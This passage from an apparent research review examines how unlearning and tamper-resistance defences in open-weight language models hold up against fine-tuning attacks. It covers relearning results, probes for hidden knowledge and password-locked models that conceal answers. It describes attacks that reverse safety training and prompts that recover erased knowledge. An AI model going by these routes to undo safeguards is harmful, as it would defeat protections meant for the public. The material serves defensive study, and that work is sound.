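With the early layers frozen, RepNoise made the model easier to corrupt. The score after the light attack was 0.73, compared with 0.47 for the original model. In another of the paper's experiments, extra safety training on refusals had almost the same effect, with a score of 0.75 after the light attack. RepNoise's stability term also trains the model on refusals, so when RepNoise can't change the early layers, it may amount to little more than extra refusal training.

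The third piece of evidence comes from the logit lens, which Rosati and colleagues used to measure how likely each layer's activations made 100 harmful and 100 harmless texts. Adversarial loss lowered the likelihood of the harmful texts mostly towards the last layer, whereas RepNoise lowered it fairly evenly at all layers. But RepNoise's ascent term trains the model to do almost exactly this, since it applies the unembedding matrix at every layer and raises the error on harmful text. The result confirms that the training achieved its objective, but not that the information is missing from the activations, because the logit lens can miss information that is there. Linear probes for harmfulness are also less accurate on RepNoise models, and this evidence is more independent because the loss contains no probe.

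### What is known about the inside of a TAR model

The clearest internal measurement of TAR comes from Qi and colleagues, who tracked gradients as they fine-tuned a published Llama 3 8B model that TAR had defended against biology attacks. In two of the TAR paper's attacks, the gradients were extremely large in the first few steps and the prediction error spiked. Qi and colleagues suspect that these gradients changed the weights too much and broke the model before it could relearn anything. In attacks without this early instability, the error fell smoothly towards zero and the model's biology score recovered consistently.

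This suggests that much of TAR's protection comes from the shape of the error surface around the released weights. If the knowledge had been missing, avoiding a bad start should have helped much less. Tamirisa and colleagues had switched to entropy to try to avoid a similar problem, in which the attacker's error jumps at the beginning and later falls. That pattern no longer appeared in the 64 simulated steps, but it did appear in some real attacks.

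An earlier version of the same defended model still had knowledge that a simple change in testing could reveal. It scored about 25% on the WMDP biology questions in the standard format, but more than 45% when Qi and colleagues put the same questions in Llama 3's chat format and extracted the choice from the model's full answer. The TAR team traced this gap to biology material accidentally included in the retain set, and the corrected version no longer had it.

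But the corrected version often wrote nonsense in reply to harmless questions, such as what microbiology is. Its score fell from 74.4% to 4.8% on grade-school arithmetic problems, from 54.7% to 21.1% on a programming test, and from 65.7% to 55.0% on MMLU. TAR clearly affects the model broadly, but RMU shows that broad effects don't require changes in many layers.

The only published examination of a TAR model's activations seems to be a plot in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026). In the plot, harmful and harmless inputs are further apart in the TAR model than in the original. It shows the version of TAR that protects refusal, which trains the attacked copy to prefer refusals to harmful answers, so a sharper distinction between the two kinds of request is expected. The plot offers no evidence about hazardous knowledge. There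 seem to be no published measurements of the size of TAR's weight changes, their rank, or their distribution over the layers.

### Editing one layer or all of them

Proud and Fram varied the number of edited layers directly. They tried to remove the ability to program in Perl from Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, while preserving Python and Bash. They judged success by running the model's programs on 33 test problems, and counted a drop of more than ten percentage points in Python or Bash as too much damage. Their version of RMU can act on any set of layers, with a separate target vector for each.

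Editing only layer 6 made the model's Perl worse gradually, and its failed programs were still recognizably Perl. In all five repeats, there was a point where the model had lost about half of its Perl ability without exceeding the damage limits. But training on eight examples restored at least half of the lost ability in all five models.

Editing all 36 layers produced a sudden collapse. In the most closely sampled run, the model's success rate started at 93.9% and declined slowly over several hundred training steps, then fell from 45.5% to 11.4% within six. After that drop, the failures were mostly truncated or empty answers. In five separate runs, the researchers tried to stop training as soon as it reached the target, but in three of those runs it damaged Bash too much first. Adding Bash to the retain set didn't help, as all five further runs also damaged Bash before reaching the target.

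The drop was even more abrupt with RepNoise. In each of eight runs, the model lost a large part of its remaining Perl ability in a single training step. At later checkpoints, its Bash score was 20 to 25 points below its original level.

An empty answer is poor evidence that an edit has removed the model's knowledge of Perl, because a model that can't finish any program will fail either way. Edits to more layers may therefore look more thorough mainly because they damage the model's ability to write programs. The experiments also don't isolate the effect of the number of layers, because changing the set of layers also changes their positions in the network, the number of trainable weights and the total strength of the edit. Position clearly matters, since an edit to layers 4, 7 and 11 caused no steady decline, while one to layers 6, 18 and 30 caused a collapse.

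Proud and Fram tested relearning after the single-layer edits but report no matching test after the all-layer ones. They found that narrow edits are easy to undo and that wide edits are hard to control, but they didn't show that wide edits are harder to undo, which is the comparison that would matter most here.

### Are spread-out changes harder to undo?

Theory gives little reason to expect that spreading a change over many layers will protect it. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reviews standard results in which the number of training steps needed depends on how sharply the error surface curves and on the total distance between the starting weights and a solution. That distance is the square root of the sum of the squared distances in the individual layers, so a change of length 8 in one layer counts about the same as a change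 of length 1.41 in each of 32 layers. Spreading the change could still matter if it altered the curvature. The paper adds that the weights that solve a new task usually lie close to the original ones, and that attempts to increase the distance have not worked as a defence.

The TAR paper contains a fairly direct test of this, although the test was run for a different purpose. Random Mapping acts on the activations of every layer, and Tamirisa and colleagues also tested it without the simulated attacks. The table shows Llama 3 8B's scores on the WMDP biology questions before and after fine-tuning, averaged over 26 attacks. The original model scored 70.5%.

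| Defence | Before attacks | After attacks | Share of the lost score recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 31.2% | 64.9% | 86% |
| Random Mapping alone | 27.3% | 61.6% | 79% |
| Random Mapping, then simulated attacks (TAR) | 28.1% | 35.2% | 17% |

Random Mapping held up only slightly better than RMU, which aims at a single layer. Nearly all of TAR's resistance came from its training against simulated attacks. These averages make TAR look stronger than it is, because an attacker needs only one success. Qi and colleagues ran attacks repeatedly, and for three kinds of attack, the best run brought the biology score above 60%.

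Rosati, Zeng and colleagues applied several defences, including RepNoise, to Llama 3.1 8B and counted how many steps of training on biology material it took to bring the WMDP score to about 60%. At four of the five attack strengths they tried, RMU lasted 23 to 40 steps and RepNoise 30 to 40. TAR lasted 66 to 126 steps, two to three times as long as RMU. Even the undefended model, which started at 48%, needed 10 to 30 steps.

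At the gentlest strength, none of the three defended models reached 60% within the limit of 510 steps. RMU reached 55.8%, RepNoise 46.8% and TAR 30.7%, so RepNoise was more resistant than RMU at this strength. But gradient difference, an unlearning method that uses neither noise nor simulated attacks, was about as resistant as RepNoise, reaching 44.4%. At the other four strengths, gradient difference lasted 50 to 223 steps on average, about as long as TAR, although its results varied a lot between runs.

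Rosati and colleagues measured how RepNoise's changes were spread over the layers of a Llama 2 model trained to resist harmful questions in general, while the relearning test used a Llama 3.1 model trained to lose biology knowledge. Nobody seems to have checked whether the changes in the second model were spread out too. If they were, the spread gave very little protection, and if they weren't, RepNoise doesn't reliably produce the property that is supposed to make it work. Either way, deep changes in one model don't guarantee resistance in another.

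### Small changes that vanish when the model is saved

Published weights are usually rounded, which makes it harder to compare how much each defence changed the network. Developers usually train with 32-bit numbers but release the weights in bf16, a much coarser 16-bit format. Near a weight of 0.0123, neighbouring bf16 values are about 0.00006 apart. If unlearning moves that weight by 0.00002, saving the model in bf16 rounds it back to its old value. In general, this rounding erases any change smaller than about 0.2% to 0.4% of the weight.

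Proud and Fram found that rounding the weights when a model is saved can undo a large part of a gentle defence. Two unlearning methods applied to Perl made the model in training much less likely to write correct solutions, but the drop in the saved copies was less than half as large, and in one case only about a seventh as large. Each method was run only once. The saved copies also did their arithmetic in lower precision, so rounding the weights may not explain the whole difference.

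Rounding can also undo most of an attack's effect. A model that had unlearned Perl regained some of that skill under the gentlest retraining, but about 82% of the gain disappeared when the researchers evaluated the model in 16 bits. Across 13 kinds of retraining, the share of the gain that disappeared rose with the share of weight changes that rounding erased (rank correlation 0.85). Stronger attacks kept nearly all their gains, so the 16-bit format offers no real protection.

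When a defence is measured by subtracting weights, rounding makes the change look sparser than it was during training. Mukherjee and colleagues ignored differences below 0.00001 when they counted changed weights, but the smallest possible difference for a bf16 weight near 0.0123 is six times that. Some weights that look untouched in published models may therefore have moved during training and then been rounded back to their original values. These weights are unchanged in the model that an attacker downloads, but a low count of changed weights doesn't prove that the training was selective.

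### Rank, sparsity and location compared

The refusal training entries below come from studies of ordinary safety training by Xue and Mirzasoleiman, Mukherjee and colleagues, and Orgad and colleagues. RMU's sparsity and location need no measurement because they follow from which matrices its code trains. Its rank is inferred from the loss, which uses a single target vector. The strongest part of the weight change probably writes along that vector, which would make the stable rank low.

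| Defence | Rank of the weight change | Share of weights changed | Layers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Measured: stable rank of about 40 to 100 in most layers of one reasoning model, though one direction per feed-forward matrix was enough | Measured, but only for broader training: 85–94% after supervised fine-tuning, about 19% in one model after preference training | Measured, also for broader training: nearly all. Refusal itself depended on five to seven layers in three models |
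| RMU | Inferred: a few strong directions | Inferred from the code: at most about 2.4% in Zephyr-7B | Inferred from the code: layers 5 to 7 in Zephyr-7B |
| RepNoise | Unknown | Unknown | Measured indirectly: fairly even across layers, relative to an attacked model. The defence needed layers 0 to 20 but not the rest |
| TAR | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The unknown cells would be easy to fill in. Both teams have published defended models, and the original Llama models are also available. Anyone with enough memory to load two models could subtract the original weights from the defended ones and calculate the rank, sparsity and size of the change in every layer.

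## Can a linear probe still read the harmful knowledge?

Linear probes can often read answers that refusal-trained models decline to give. On RMU models, they do little better than guessing, even though much of the lost benchmark score returns when researchers remove a vector from the activations or train the model on arithmetic. These results are compatible because a probe reads only what the model has computed for a given input, and RMU seems to stop the model from computing the answer.

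### How researchers train and score a probe

To train a probe, researchers run a model on hundreds or thousands of labelled texts and record its activations at one layer, usually at the last token or averaged over several tokens. They then fit a linear classifier to these vectors and leave the model's own weights alone. For a yes-or-no label, the probe computes

score = w·x + b,

where x is the activation vector, w is a list of learned weights and b is a learned offset. A positive score means "yes". For a question with four options, the probe has a separate w and b for each option and picks the option with the highest score. Researchers usually train one probe per layer and test each on texts they kept out of the training.

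For yes-or-no labels, many papers report the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

### Detecting harm and reading answers

An answer probe measures hazardous knowledge by predicting which answer to a hazardous question is correct. A harmfulness probe predicts only whether a text is harmful, so it doesn't measure that knowledge.

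Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, found that harmfulness probes rely partly on how alarming a text sounds. Tsatsos trained the probes for four base models on 450 prompts in which safe and unsafe requests share the same worrying words, such as how to kill a Python process and how to kill a person. On a separate set of prompts, the probes still flagged 29% to 42% of the benign requests that sounded harmful.

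*LUMOS* (2026) describes a typical answer probe. The researchers join a question to a candidate answer, record the activations at the last token, and train a classifier to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Where possible, they use incorrect answers that the model wrote, so that the probe can't succeed just by detecting implausible text. The four-option probes that Li and colleagues trained on WMDP have a harder task, because they work only if the activations already reflect a comparison between the options.

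Membership probes predict whether a text belonged to the forget set, so they don't read answers either. Goel and colleagues found that these probes still worked after every major unlearning method they tested on a Llama model.

### What to compare a probe with

A probe that only guesses can score above the 25% expected by chance. If researchers train on half of WMDP's biology questions, about 637 remain for testing, and a guessing probe will score between roughly 21.6% and 28.4% in 95% of cases. If they train probes at 32 layers and report the best one, luck alone could produce a score of about 28.5%. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) corrects for this by shuffling the labels many times and comparing the best layer's score on the real labels with the best layer's score on each shuffled set.

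A control task checks whether the probe is learning something superficial. Researchers replace the true labels with arbitrary ones that depend only on something like a word in the question, then train the same kind of probe again. If it does as well as before, its success on the real task may come from memorizing words. Comparing the probe with a classifier that sees only the text is a similar check. Tsatsos found that the probes beat such a classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 in AUC on the prompts with shared alarming words. On the separate set, the margin was as small as 0.03 for one model.

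A probe's low score on a defended model is informative only if the same probe works on the original model. Researchers can train a new probe on the defended model or apply the original model's probe unchanged. The unchanged probe will fail if the defence has moved the information to another direction, although it may still work if the movement is small. In Tsatsos's experiments, further training turned the direction separating safe from unsafe prompts by 17 to 35 degrees, but the AUC of the unchanged probes on the original prompt set changed by at most 0.027.

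Finally, the test questions should cover topics that were not in the probe's training data. Otherwise the probe may learn a fact from one question and use it to answer another, and its success would not be evidence about the model. Luo and colleagues applied a strict version of this control to their artificial grammar. They trained a probe only on grammatical rules that the model's later training kept, and tested it on rules that the later training left out. Such a probe succeeds only if the model still represents the missing rules in the same way as the others.

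### Refusal-trained models

In *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) studied three chat models with 2 to 9 billion weights. They used jailbreaks to get numerical answers to questions the models usually refuse, such as the average IQ in a country or the rate of substance abuse in an occupation. Separately, they ran each model on a harmless sentence that only mentioned the country or occupation, and trained a linear probe to predict the jailbroken answer from the activations.

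For the largest model, the correlation between the probe's predictions and the numbers the model gave when jailbroken was typically around 0.7 and sometimes above 0.9. Correlations were lower for the smaller models, though many were still about 0.6. Probes trained on the base models, which don't refuse, sometimes worked nearly as well on the chat versions, so refusal training had apparently left these representations in place. The chat models also seem to use the information. When jailbroken models compared pairs of occupations by IQ or by the share of women, the resulting rankings correlated above 0.7 with the probe's predictions.

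These results are weaker evidence about hazardous facts. The probes' labels were the models' own answers, true or false. A probe could predict a model's guess about a country's IQ from how the model represents the country's wealth, even if the model stores no IQ figure for that country. A hazardous fact, such as the effect of a particular mutation, may have no such correlate.

In *DANGERLENS*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) asked whether models that refuse equally well can still differ internally. They made two versions of each of three Qwen1.5 models. One received refusal training on 1,000 examples. The other first trained on harmful answers to the same 1,000 requests, then received the same refusal training. Both versions complied with almost none of the harmful requests in a standard test.

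The researchers then used a Jacobian lens, which is similar to the logit lens but first converts a middle layer's activations into the form they would take at the last layer. At four points in each answer they listed the 20 highest-ranked words, and another language model marked those that named a harmful goal or a means to it. The versions with earlier harmful training had more such words on average at all three model sizes, mostly in the middle and later layers. The 4-billion-weight model had the largest average difference, 0.106 words per list, or about one extra word in every nine or ten lists. At the layer where that model's difference peaked, it was one extra word in every four lists.

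This small difference depends on how it is measured. When Yang and colleagues used the ordinary logit lens on one set of training runs, the difference fell from 0.121 to 0.052 in the middle-sized model and disappeared in the smallest. They also took each model's readings at points in its own answer, so different wording in the refusals could explain part of the gap. Words such as "phishing" and "credentials" also identify the subject of a harmful plan without giving the plan itself. However, the versions with earlier harmful training became harmful faster when the researchers later trained both versions on harmful examples, so the earlier training had left some real difference. Matched refusal rates are therefore poor evidence that two models are the same inside.

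### Unlearned models and RepNoise

For unlearned models, the most direct comparison comes from Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*. Their method, Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), trains a model to continue hazardous text as a novice would. For each possible next token x, the target probability is proportional to

P(x) · (P(x | novice) / P(x | expert))^η,

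where the two conditional probabilities come from the original model after a sentence that attributes the text to a novice or to an expert, and η sets the strength. If a technical term has a probability of 40% in an expert's text and 10% in a novice's, setting η to 1 divides its weight by four. ELM makes these changes through low-rank additions to early layers.

The researchers repeated Li and colleagues' answer probes on versions of Zephyr-7B and also measured the length of the activations on hazardous text.

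| Model | Biology score | Computer security score | Answer probes | Length of activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.4% | 44.3% | The reference | The reference |
| RMU | 30.5% | 27.3% | Near chance at all layers | Abnormal from the early layers onwards |
| ELM | 29.7% | 27.2% | Near chance at all layers | Abnormal early, normal from the middle layers |
| RepNoise | 29.7% | 37.7% | Partly successful, mainly in computer security | Almost unchanged |

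A probe should find some harmful knowledge in the RepNoise model, because that model still answered 37.7% of the computer security questions correctly and so had lost only about a third of the original model's advantage over guessing. Similar vector lengths also don't show that the vectors are unchanged, since a vector can keep its length and point in a completely different direction. Gandikota and colleagues suggest that the persistent disruption in RMU makes its text incoherent, which is consistent with ELM's more fluent output.

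Rosati and colleagues, who developed RepNoise, instead trained probes to distinguish harmful text from harmless text. They took 15,000 questions and answers, half of them unsafe, and averaged the activations over each text at every layer. They trained the probes on 80% of the examples and tested them on the rest, using ten random seeds. The probes were significantly less accurate on the RepNoise model than on the original model or the one defended with adversarial loss. Accuracy did not recover after a harmful fine-tuning attack on the RepNoise model, and the researchers concluded that RepNoise had removed information about harmfulness that the attack could not restore.

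The experiment labels text only as "safe" or "unsafe", so it doesn't measure harmful content. When the researchers attacked the undefended model, its answers became much more harmful, but the probe's accuracy didn't increase. A model can evidently produce more unsafe text without distinguishing it more sharply from safe text. The probe's failure to recover accuracy after the attack on RepNoise is ambiguous for another reason. If the attack failed to make the model harmful, as most attacks in the paper did, there is little reason to expect the model's activations to change.

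The ten seeds also repeat only the probe's training, on the same defended model, so they don't measure how sensitive RepNoise itself is to the seed. Training a new RepNoise model with another seed can give a much weaker defence. The probed model was an earlier version, trained with β = 4 instead of the 0.001 used for the main results, so its activations may differ from those of the model that resisted the attacks.

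### A readout for concealed answers

In September 2026, Dingeto proposed an answer probe meant to distinguish a model that hides an answer from one that no longer has it. The method borrows from a forensic test in which an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible false ones and looks for a stronger response to it. The model reads a question with its options, and the probe uses the activation vector at the last token of each option. From questions that the model is known to answer correctly, the method computes

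w = average of (x_right − mean of x_wrong),

where x_right belongs to the correct option and the mean is over the incorrect ones. On a new question, the probe picks the option for which w·x is largest.

The table gives the probe's accuracy on questions whose answers a model conceals or has unlearned. Dingeto compares this with a baseline, the probe's accuracy on questions whose answers the model does not know. The password-locked model was trained to answer badly unless the prompt contained a password. Circuit breaking is a defence that redirects activations on unwanted inputs.

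| Model | Right option identified | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, trained to answer wrongly without a trigger | 85% | 30% |
| Gemma 2 9B, password-locked | 93% | About 30% |
| Gemma 2 9B, circuit-broken | 90% | About 30% |
| Gemma 2 9B after RMU | 39% (85% before) | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-7B after RMU | 36% (85% before) | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-7B after NPO | 38% (85% before) | 35% |

The direction w also affects Gemma's answers. When Dingeto added it to the tokens of a wrong option, the model chose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions. The probe is therefore reading something that the model uses, which an ordinary probe result can't establish. In a separate run, unlearning only computer security reduced the probe's accuracy on that subject to 34%, but also reduced its accuracy on biology from 91% to 68%, so the effect was only partly specific to computer security.

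Dingeto distinguishes concealment from erasure without using the probe. An answer counts as concealed if a prompt, password or trigger can bring it back without any change to the weights. Otherwise it counts as erased, even if fine-tuning might still restore it. By this criterion, Dingeto classifies RMU and NPO as erasure.

For RMU, at least on Zephyr, that classification is doubtful. Łucki and colleagues found prompts that restored most of the RMU model's lost biology score without changing its weights, so the criterion, taken literally, would classify the model as concealing much of its knowledge. Yet Dingeto's probe identified the right option only 46% of the time on an RMU version of Zephyr, down from 91% before RMU. Low probe accuracy therefore doesn't rule out knowledge that a prompt can recover. Dingeto also says that the method can't distinguish erased knowledge from knowledge the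 model never had, and that training against the probe can defeat it.

### Why probes miss knowledge that later returns

Ablation, training on arithmetic, and Deeb and Roger's retraining test all recover knowledge from RMU models. There are three plausible reasons why linear probes would miss it.

The added vector might drown out an answer that is still present in the activations. A constant vector can't do this to a linear probe by itself. If RMU adds a vector v to every activation, the probe's score becomes

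w·(x + v) + b = w·x + (w·v + b),

and training can absorb the extra constant into the offset. If the length of the vector varies from question to question, the probe can still ignore it by choosing weights at right angles to it. Dingeto's method cancels any vector that is the same for all the options, because it compares them with one another, and it also fails on RMU.

The disturbance could more plausibly drown out the answer in later layers, where it no longer points in one direction and a probe trained on only a few hundred questions may be unable to separate the two. But in the ELM model, activation lengths return to normal by the middle layers and the probes still fail, which is evidence that a probe can fail without abnormally long activations.

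The activations might instead encode the answer non-linearly. A linear probe couldn't use it then, however much mutual information the activations carry. V-information formalizes this distinction between the information present and the information a given type of probe can use. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* might seem to support this possibility. It turned WMDP's biology questions into open questions, trained a decoder for each layer on 80% of them, and had each decoder write answers to the rest, which a language model graded from 1 to 4. The decoder recovered considerably more from the version of Zephyr unlearned with RMU than from versions unlearned with NPO or a simplified variant of NPO, although the RMU version had the lowest multiple-choice score of the three. The paper concludes that linear multiple-choice probes can miss knowledge that remains in the activations.

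But the decoder is linear at each token. It starts as a copy of the unembedding matrix, and training then adjusts it. If it succeeds, the information it uses can't be encoded in a purely non-linear way. The decoder differs from the earlier probes in its task, which is to predict the words of an answer instead of naming an option. The model processes each word written so far before the decoder predicts the next.

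It is also unclear how much of the recovered content came from the model rather than the decoder. Zephyr's unembedding matrix has about 131 million entries, and a decoder that large can learn from roughly a thousand biology answers which terms tend to appear in them. A grader who gives partial credit might then reward a wrong answer for using the right vocabulary. Training the same decoder on a model that had never seen the material would show how much of the credit comes from vocabulary alone, but the main experiments don't include that comparison.

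The remaining possibility, and the best supported, is that the knowledge is in weights that go unused when their input is disrupted. Suppose someone asks when the WHO began. The early layers represent the organization and the question about its founding, and a later layer supplies "1948". If RMU's vector prevents the later layer from detecting the WHO, no activation will contain the year, but the weights that supply it are unchanged. A probe on the activations could then give the year only if the probe itself already contained it.

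This is consistent with RMU editing only layers 5 to 7 of Zephyr's 32. Dingeto could not read the correct option in the early layers of Gemma 2 9B, and accuracy peaked at layer 24 of 43. If Zephyr is similar, RMU intervenes before the answer would normally become readable. Ablating the vector while the model runs lets the later layers function as usual, and the score recovers without further training or new facts.

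On this account, a failed answer probe adds little evidence beyond a failed benchmark, since both depend on the same interrupted computation. Researchers could test this explanation by removing the vector either during the run or afterward, from the recorded activations. If the probe succeeds when they remove it afterward, that would mean the model had already computed the answer with the vector present. If the probe succeeds only when they remove the vector during the run, that would mean the vector had kept the model from computing the answer.

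## Does further training turn a defended model back into the original?

Further training usually brings back the original model's behaviour. With RMU and several other unlearning methods, it also reverses most of the largest changes in the activations. Nobody seems to have measured whether the weights return to their original values. Some experiments suggest that fine-tuning can restore a behaviour through a different mechanism from the original one.

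The answer affects how developers should build a defence. If attacks undo the defence, developers can look for changes that are slow to reverse, but guarding the original mechanism won't help much if attacks can work around the defence.

### Three kinds of return

Two networks with the same weights compute the same activations and give the same answers, but networks with different weights can also behave identically, as with the rescaled queries and keys described earlier. The strongest claim is therefore that further training restores the original weights, and the weakest is that it restores the original behaviour.

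Researchers measure whether behaviour has returned by comparing test scores, and they usually report the share of the lost score that an attack recovers. Even if the score recovers, the attacked model may get different questions right than the original did.

Researchers run the original, defended and attacked models on the same texts to measure how closely the activations return to those of the original. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) uses several comparisons. One checks whether the activations still vary along the same main directions, and another measures how far their average has moved. A third, centred kernel alignment, checks whether texts that are close together in one model are also close together in the other. Rotating the activations doesn't change this score, so two models can match perfectly even if the later layers of one couldn't use the activations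 of the other.

In tests on the open model Yi-6B, one unlearning method lowered accuracy on the forget set from 78.9% to about 71%, and relearning raised it to about 77%. The researchers attribute the easy recovery to representations that had stayed largely intact. If so, further training had little change in the activations to reverse. After many unlearning requests in a row, some models collapsed on all subjects. Further training restored only some of these models, and prompts and worked examples restored none.

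The simplest way to check whether the weights have returned is to measure their distance from the original weights. Suppose a defence moves the weights 10 units away. If an attack then moves them 8 units straight back, they end up 2 units from the original. If it instead moves them 8 units at right angles to the defence's change, they end up √(10² + 8²), or about 12.8 units away, which is further than before the attack. Either attack might restore the same test score.

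Another test follows the straight line between two models,

θ(t) = (1 − t)·θ₁ + t·θ₂,

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the two sets of weights and t runs from 0 to 1. Researchers evaluate the mixed model at points along the line. If the error never rises above what the two ends would lead one to expect, the models have linear mode connectivity. If it rises in between, there is a barrier. Earlier work on image classifiers found that models without a barrier between them tend to rely on similar features, so researchers use the test as a rough sign of shared mechanisms.

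### The largest changes are the easiest to reverse

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, measured how much activations returned along each direction. They recorded the outputs of the feed-forward parts of all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B on a forget set about computer security. They used principal component analysis to rank the directions by how much the original model's activations varied along them. A few dominant components accounted for most of the variation, and thousands of minor components for the rest.

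Let h_o, h_u and h_r be the activations of the original model, the unlearned model and the model after relearning, and let v_k be the k-th component. The share of the change that falls on this component is

change ratio = |(h_u − h_o)·v_k| / Σ_j |(h_u − h_o)·v_j|,

and the share of that change that relearning reverses is

recovery ratio = (h_u − h_r)·v_k / (h_u − h_o)·v_k.

If the activation along some component is 10 in the original model, 2 after unlearning and 9 after relearning, the recovery ratio is (2 − 9)/(2 − 10), or 87.5%.

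Unlearning by gradient ascent, which raises the model's error on the forget set, mostly moved the dominant components. Relearning reversed these changes, often by more than 90%, but reversed much less of the change along the minor components. Xiao and colleagues found the same pattern with NPO, RMU and MLP Breaking, which pushes the feed-forward outputs to be perpendicular to their original values. The pattern also held when they trained only small low-rank additions to the weights, and when they used a quarter of the forget set.

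This is the best evidence that relearning restores the original activations, but it has weaknesses. The attack was Deeb and Roger's retraining test, but the activations were measured on the whole forget set, and the attack could train on four fifths of it. Some of the return may therefore come from learning those facts again. The low recovery of minor components is also less certain than the high recovery of dominant ones, because unlearning hardly moved the minor components. The recovery ratio for them divides by a number close to zero, so a small unrelated movement can change it a lot.

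A model can still be far from normal after 90% recovery. In the earlier toy example, RMU added a vector of length 300 to a signal of length 10. Reversing 90% of that change would leave an added vector of length 30, and after normalization the signal would reach the next layer at about a third of its usual strength.

### Why dominant components might return first

Xiao and colleagues derive an approximate formula for the recovery ratio:

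recovery ratio ≈ 1 − exp(−c·σ²·T),

where σ² is the variance of the original activations along the component, T is the number of relearning steps, and c is a constant that depends on the model and the training. Suppose c·T is 0.05. A component with a variance of 100 has then recovered 1 − e⁻⁵, or about 99%, while one with a variance of 1 has recovered 1 − e^(−0.05), or about 5%. The second component would need 100 times as many steps to catch up.

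The exponential comes from assuming that each step removes a fixed fraction of the remaining displacement, and that this fraction is larger for components with more variance. The formula implies that all components eventually return. The paper explains why minor components might never do so by adding that each training step averages over several texts. The effects of texts on the same topic tend to add up along dominant components but mostly cancel along minor ones, where each text pushes in a different direction.

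The derivation assumes that activations respond linearly to small weight changes, and that the response has the same simple form for all texts. If the second assumption were literally true, each training step would move every text's activations by the same vector, so the model could not forget one fact and keep another. Xiao and colleagues describe the assumption as exact only for infinitely wide networks and use it to find the general trend. The proof also treats RMU's target vector as small noise, although RMU works by making that vector long. The formula is therefore a plausible account of why dominant components return first, but the measurements are better evidence than the proof, especially for RMU.

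### Moving the change to minor components

If changes to minor components last longer, a defence should make its changes there. Xiao and colleagues do this with Minor Component Unlearning (MCU). Before computing the unlearning loss, MCU subtracts from each activation the part that lies along the mean activation and the top few principal components, so the loss acts only on what remains. They combine MCU with Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), an earlier method by Sondej and Yang that removes widely shared directions from each weight update.

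The table shows results on computer security questions from WMDP. Accuracy here is the average probability the model gives to the correct option. SAM, or sharpness-aware minimization, trains a model toward weights around which the error changes slowly.

| Method | MMLU | Accuracy after unlearning | Accuracy after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.1 | 57.6 (no unlearning) | |
| RMU | 52.8 | 28.7 | 54.6 |
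| RMU + MCU | 49.3 | 28.8 | 53.9 |
| RMU + CIR | 64.1 | 28.0 | 50.5 |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 64.7 | 31.7 | 43.3 |
| MLP Breaking | 61.8 | 27.3 | 55.8 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 65.0 | 20.2 | 37.2 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 64.7 | 25.9 | 31.6 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + SAM | 65.3 | 26.2 | 28.5 |

Adding MCU to RMU alone changed almost nothing, while adding it to RMU with CIR lowered accuracy after relearning from 50.5% to 43.3%. This may be because MCU restricts the loss but not the resulting weight changes, which can still move the dominant components. The paper acknowledges this, and it reports where the changes went only for models that also used CIR.

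The versions with MCU had often forgotten less to begin with, so a smaller rise in their scores could be misleading. In a fairer comparison, Xiao and colleagues chose two versions of MLP Breaking with CIR that both scored about 24% after unlearning. Relearning raised the version without MCU to 38.9% and the version with it to 32.6%. The held-out fifth of the 203 questions contains only about 41, so this six-point gap amounts to two or three questions. But MCU also lowered accuracy after relearning on biology questions and historical dates, and in two other model families.

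Another experiment tested whether the choice of components matters. Removing the top-ranked components from the loss lowered accuracy after relearning to 31.6%. Removing the same number of middle-ranked or random components left it at about 37%, no better than CIR alone. This is better evidence for the explanation than the recovery ratios, because the experiment changed the supposed cause and measured the effect.

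MCU isn't clearly the best way to use the idea, because SAM sometimes did better. With MLP Breaking and CIR, SAM did better than MCU in computer security but worse in biology and on dates. With RMU and CIR, SAM did better in biology but lost about six more points on MMLU. Xiao and colleagues describe SAM's benefit as limited and inconsistent.

Another experiment trained defended models directly to reproduce the original model's activations on part of the forget set. An attacker with the original model wouldn't need to do this, but it is a useful test of how much depends on the activations. The model unlearned with gradient ascent went from 25.2% to 58.6%, slightly above the original. MLP Breaking with CIR rose from 19.1% to 35.8%. With MCU added, it rose only from 25.8% to 28.7%. The paper doesn't report how closely the activations matched afterwards, so in the last case they may have failed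 to return, or returned without restoring the answers.

According to Xiao and colleagues, CIR changes the weights in directions where the error curves gently, so relearning reverses those changes slowly. If each step removes 1% of the remaining change, about 5% of the original change is left after 300 steps, but if each step removes 0.01%, about 97% is left. This calculation assumes that relearning moves the weights back toward their original values, so it predicts only how fast they return.

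### Distance and straight paths between weights

The clearest evidence that weight distance matters comes from image classifiers small enough for researchers to train a comparison model from scratch without the forgotten data. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) made classifiers unlearn 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes. Several methods reduced accuracy on these pictures to around 50%, about the same as in the comparison model. Fine-tuning on the remaining pictures alone then raised accuracy on the forgotten ones to nearly 100%. The same fine-tuning left the comparison model at about 50%, so the unlearned models must have kept information about the forgotten pictures.

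Methods that moved the weights further from the original generally resisted relearning better. Methods that were easy to reverse tended to produce models with no barrier on the straight line to the original, whereas the model trained from scratch had one. Siddiqui and colleagues found that distance predicted resistance to relearning more reliably than the presence of a barrier did. A method designed to create a barrier did so, but it moved the weights relatively little and protected the model less than methods that increased the distance.

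Two defences build on this finding. One pushes the weights away from their original values, and the other adds random noise to every weight, then repairs the model by training on the retain set. Both resisted relearning much better than earlier methods, although the most resistant models also had the lowest accuracy on new pictures. TAR, tested in the same classifiers, did not make the unlearning methods it was meant to protect any more resistant to relearning.

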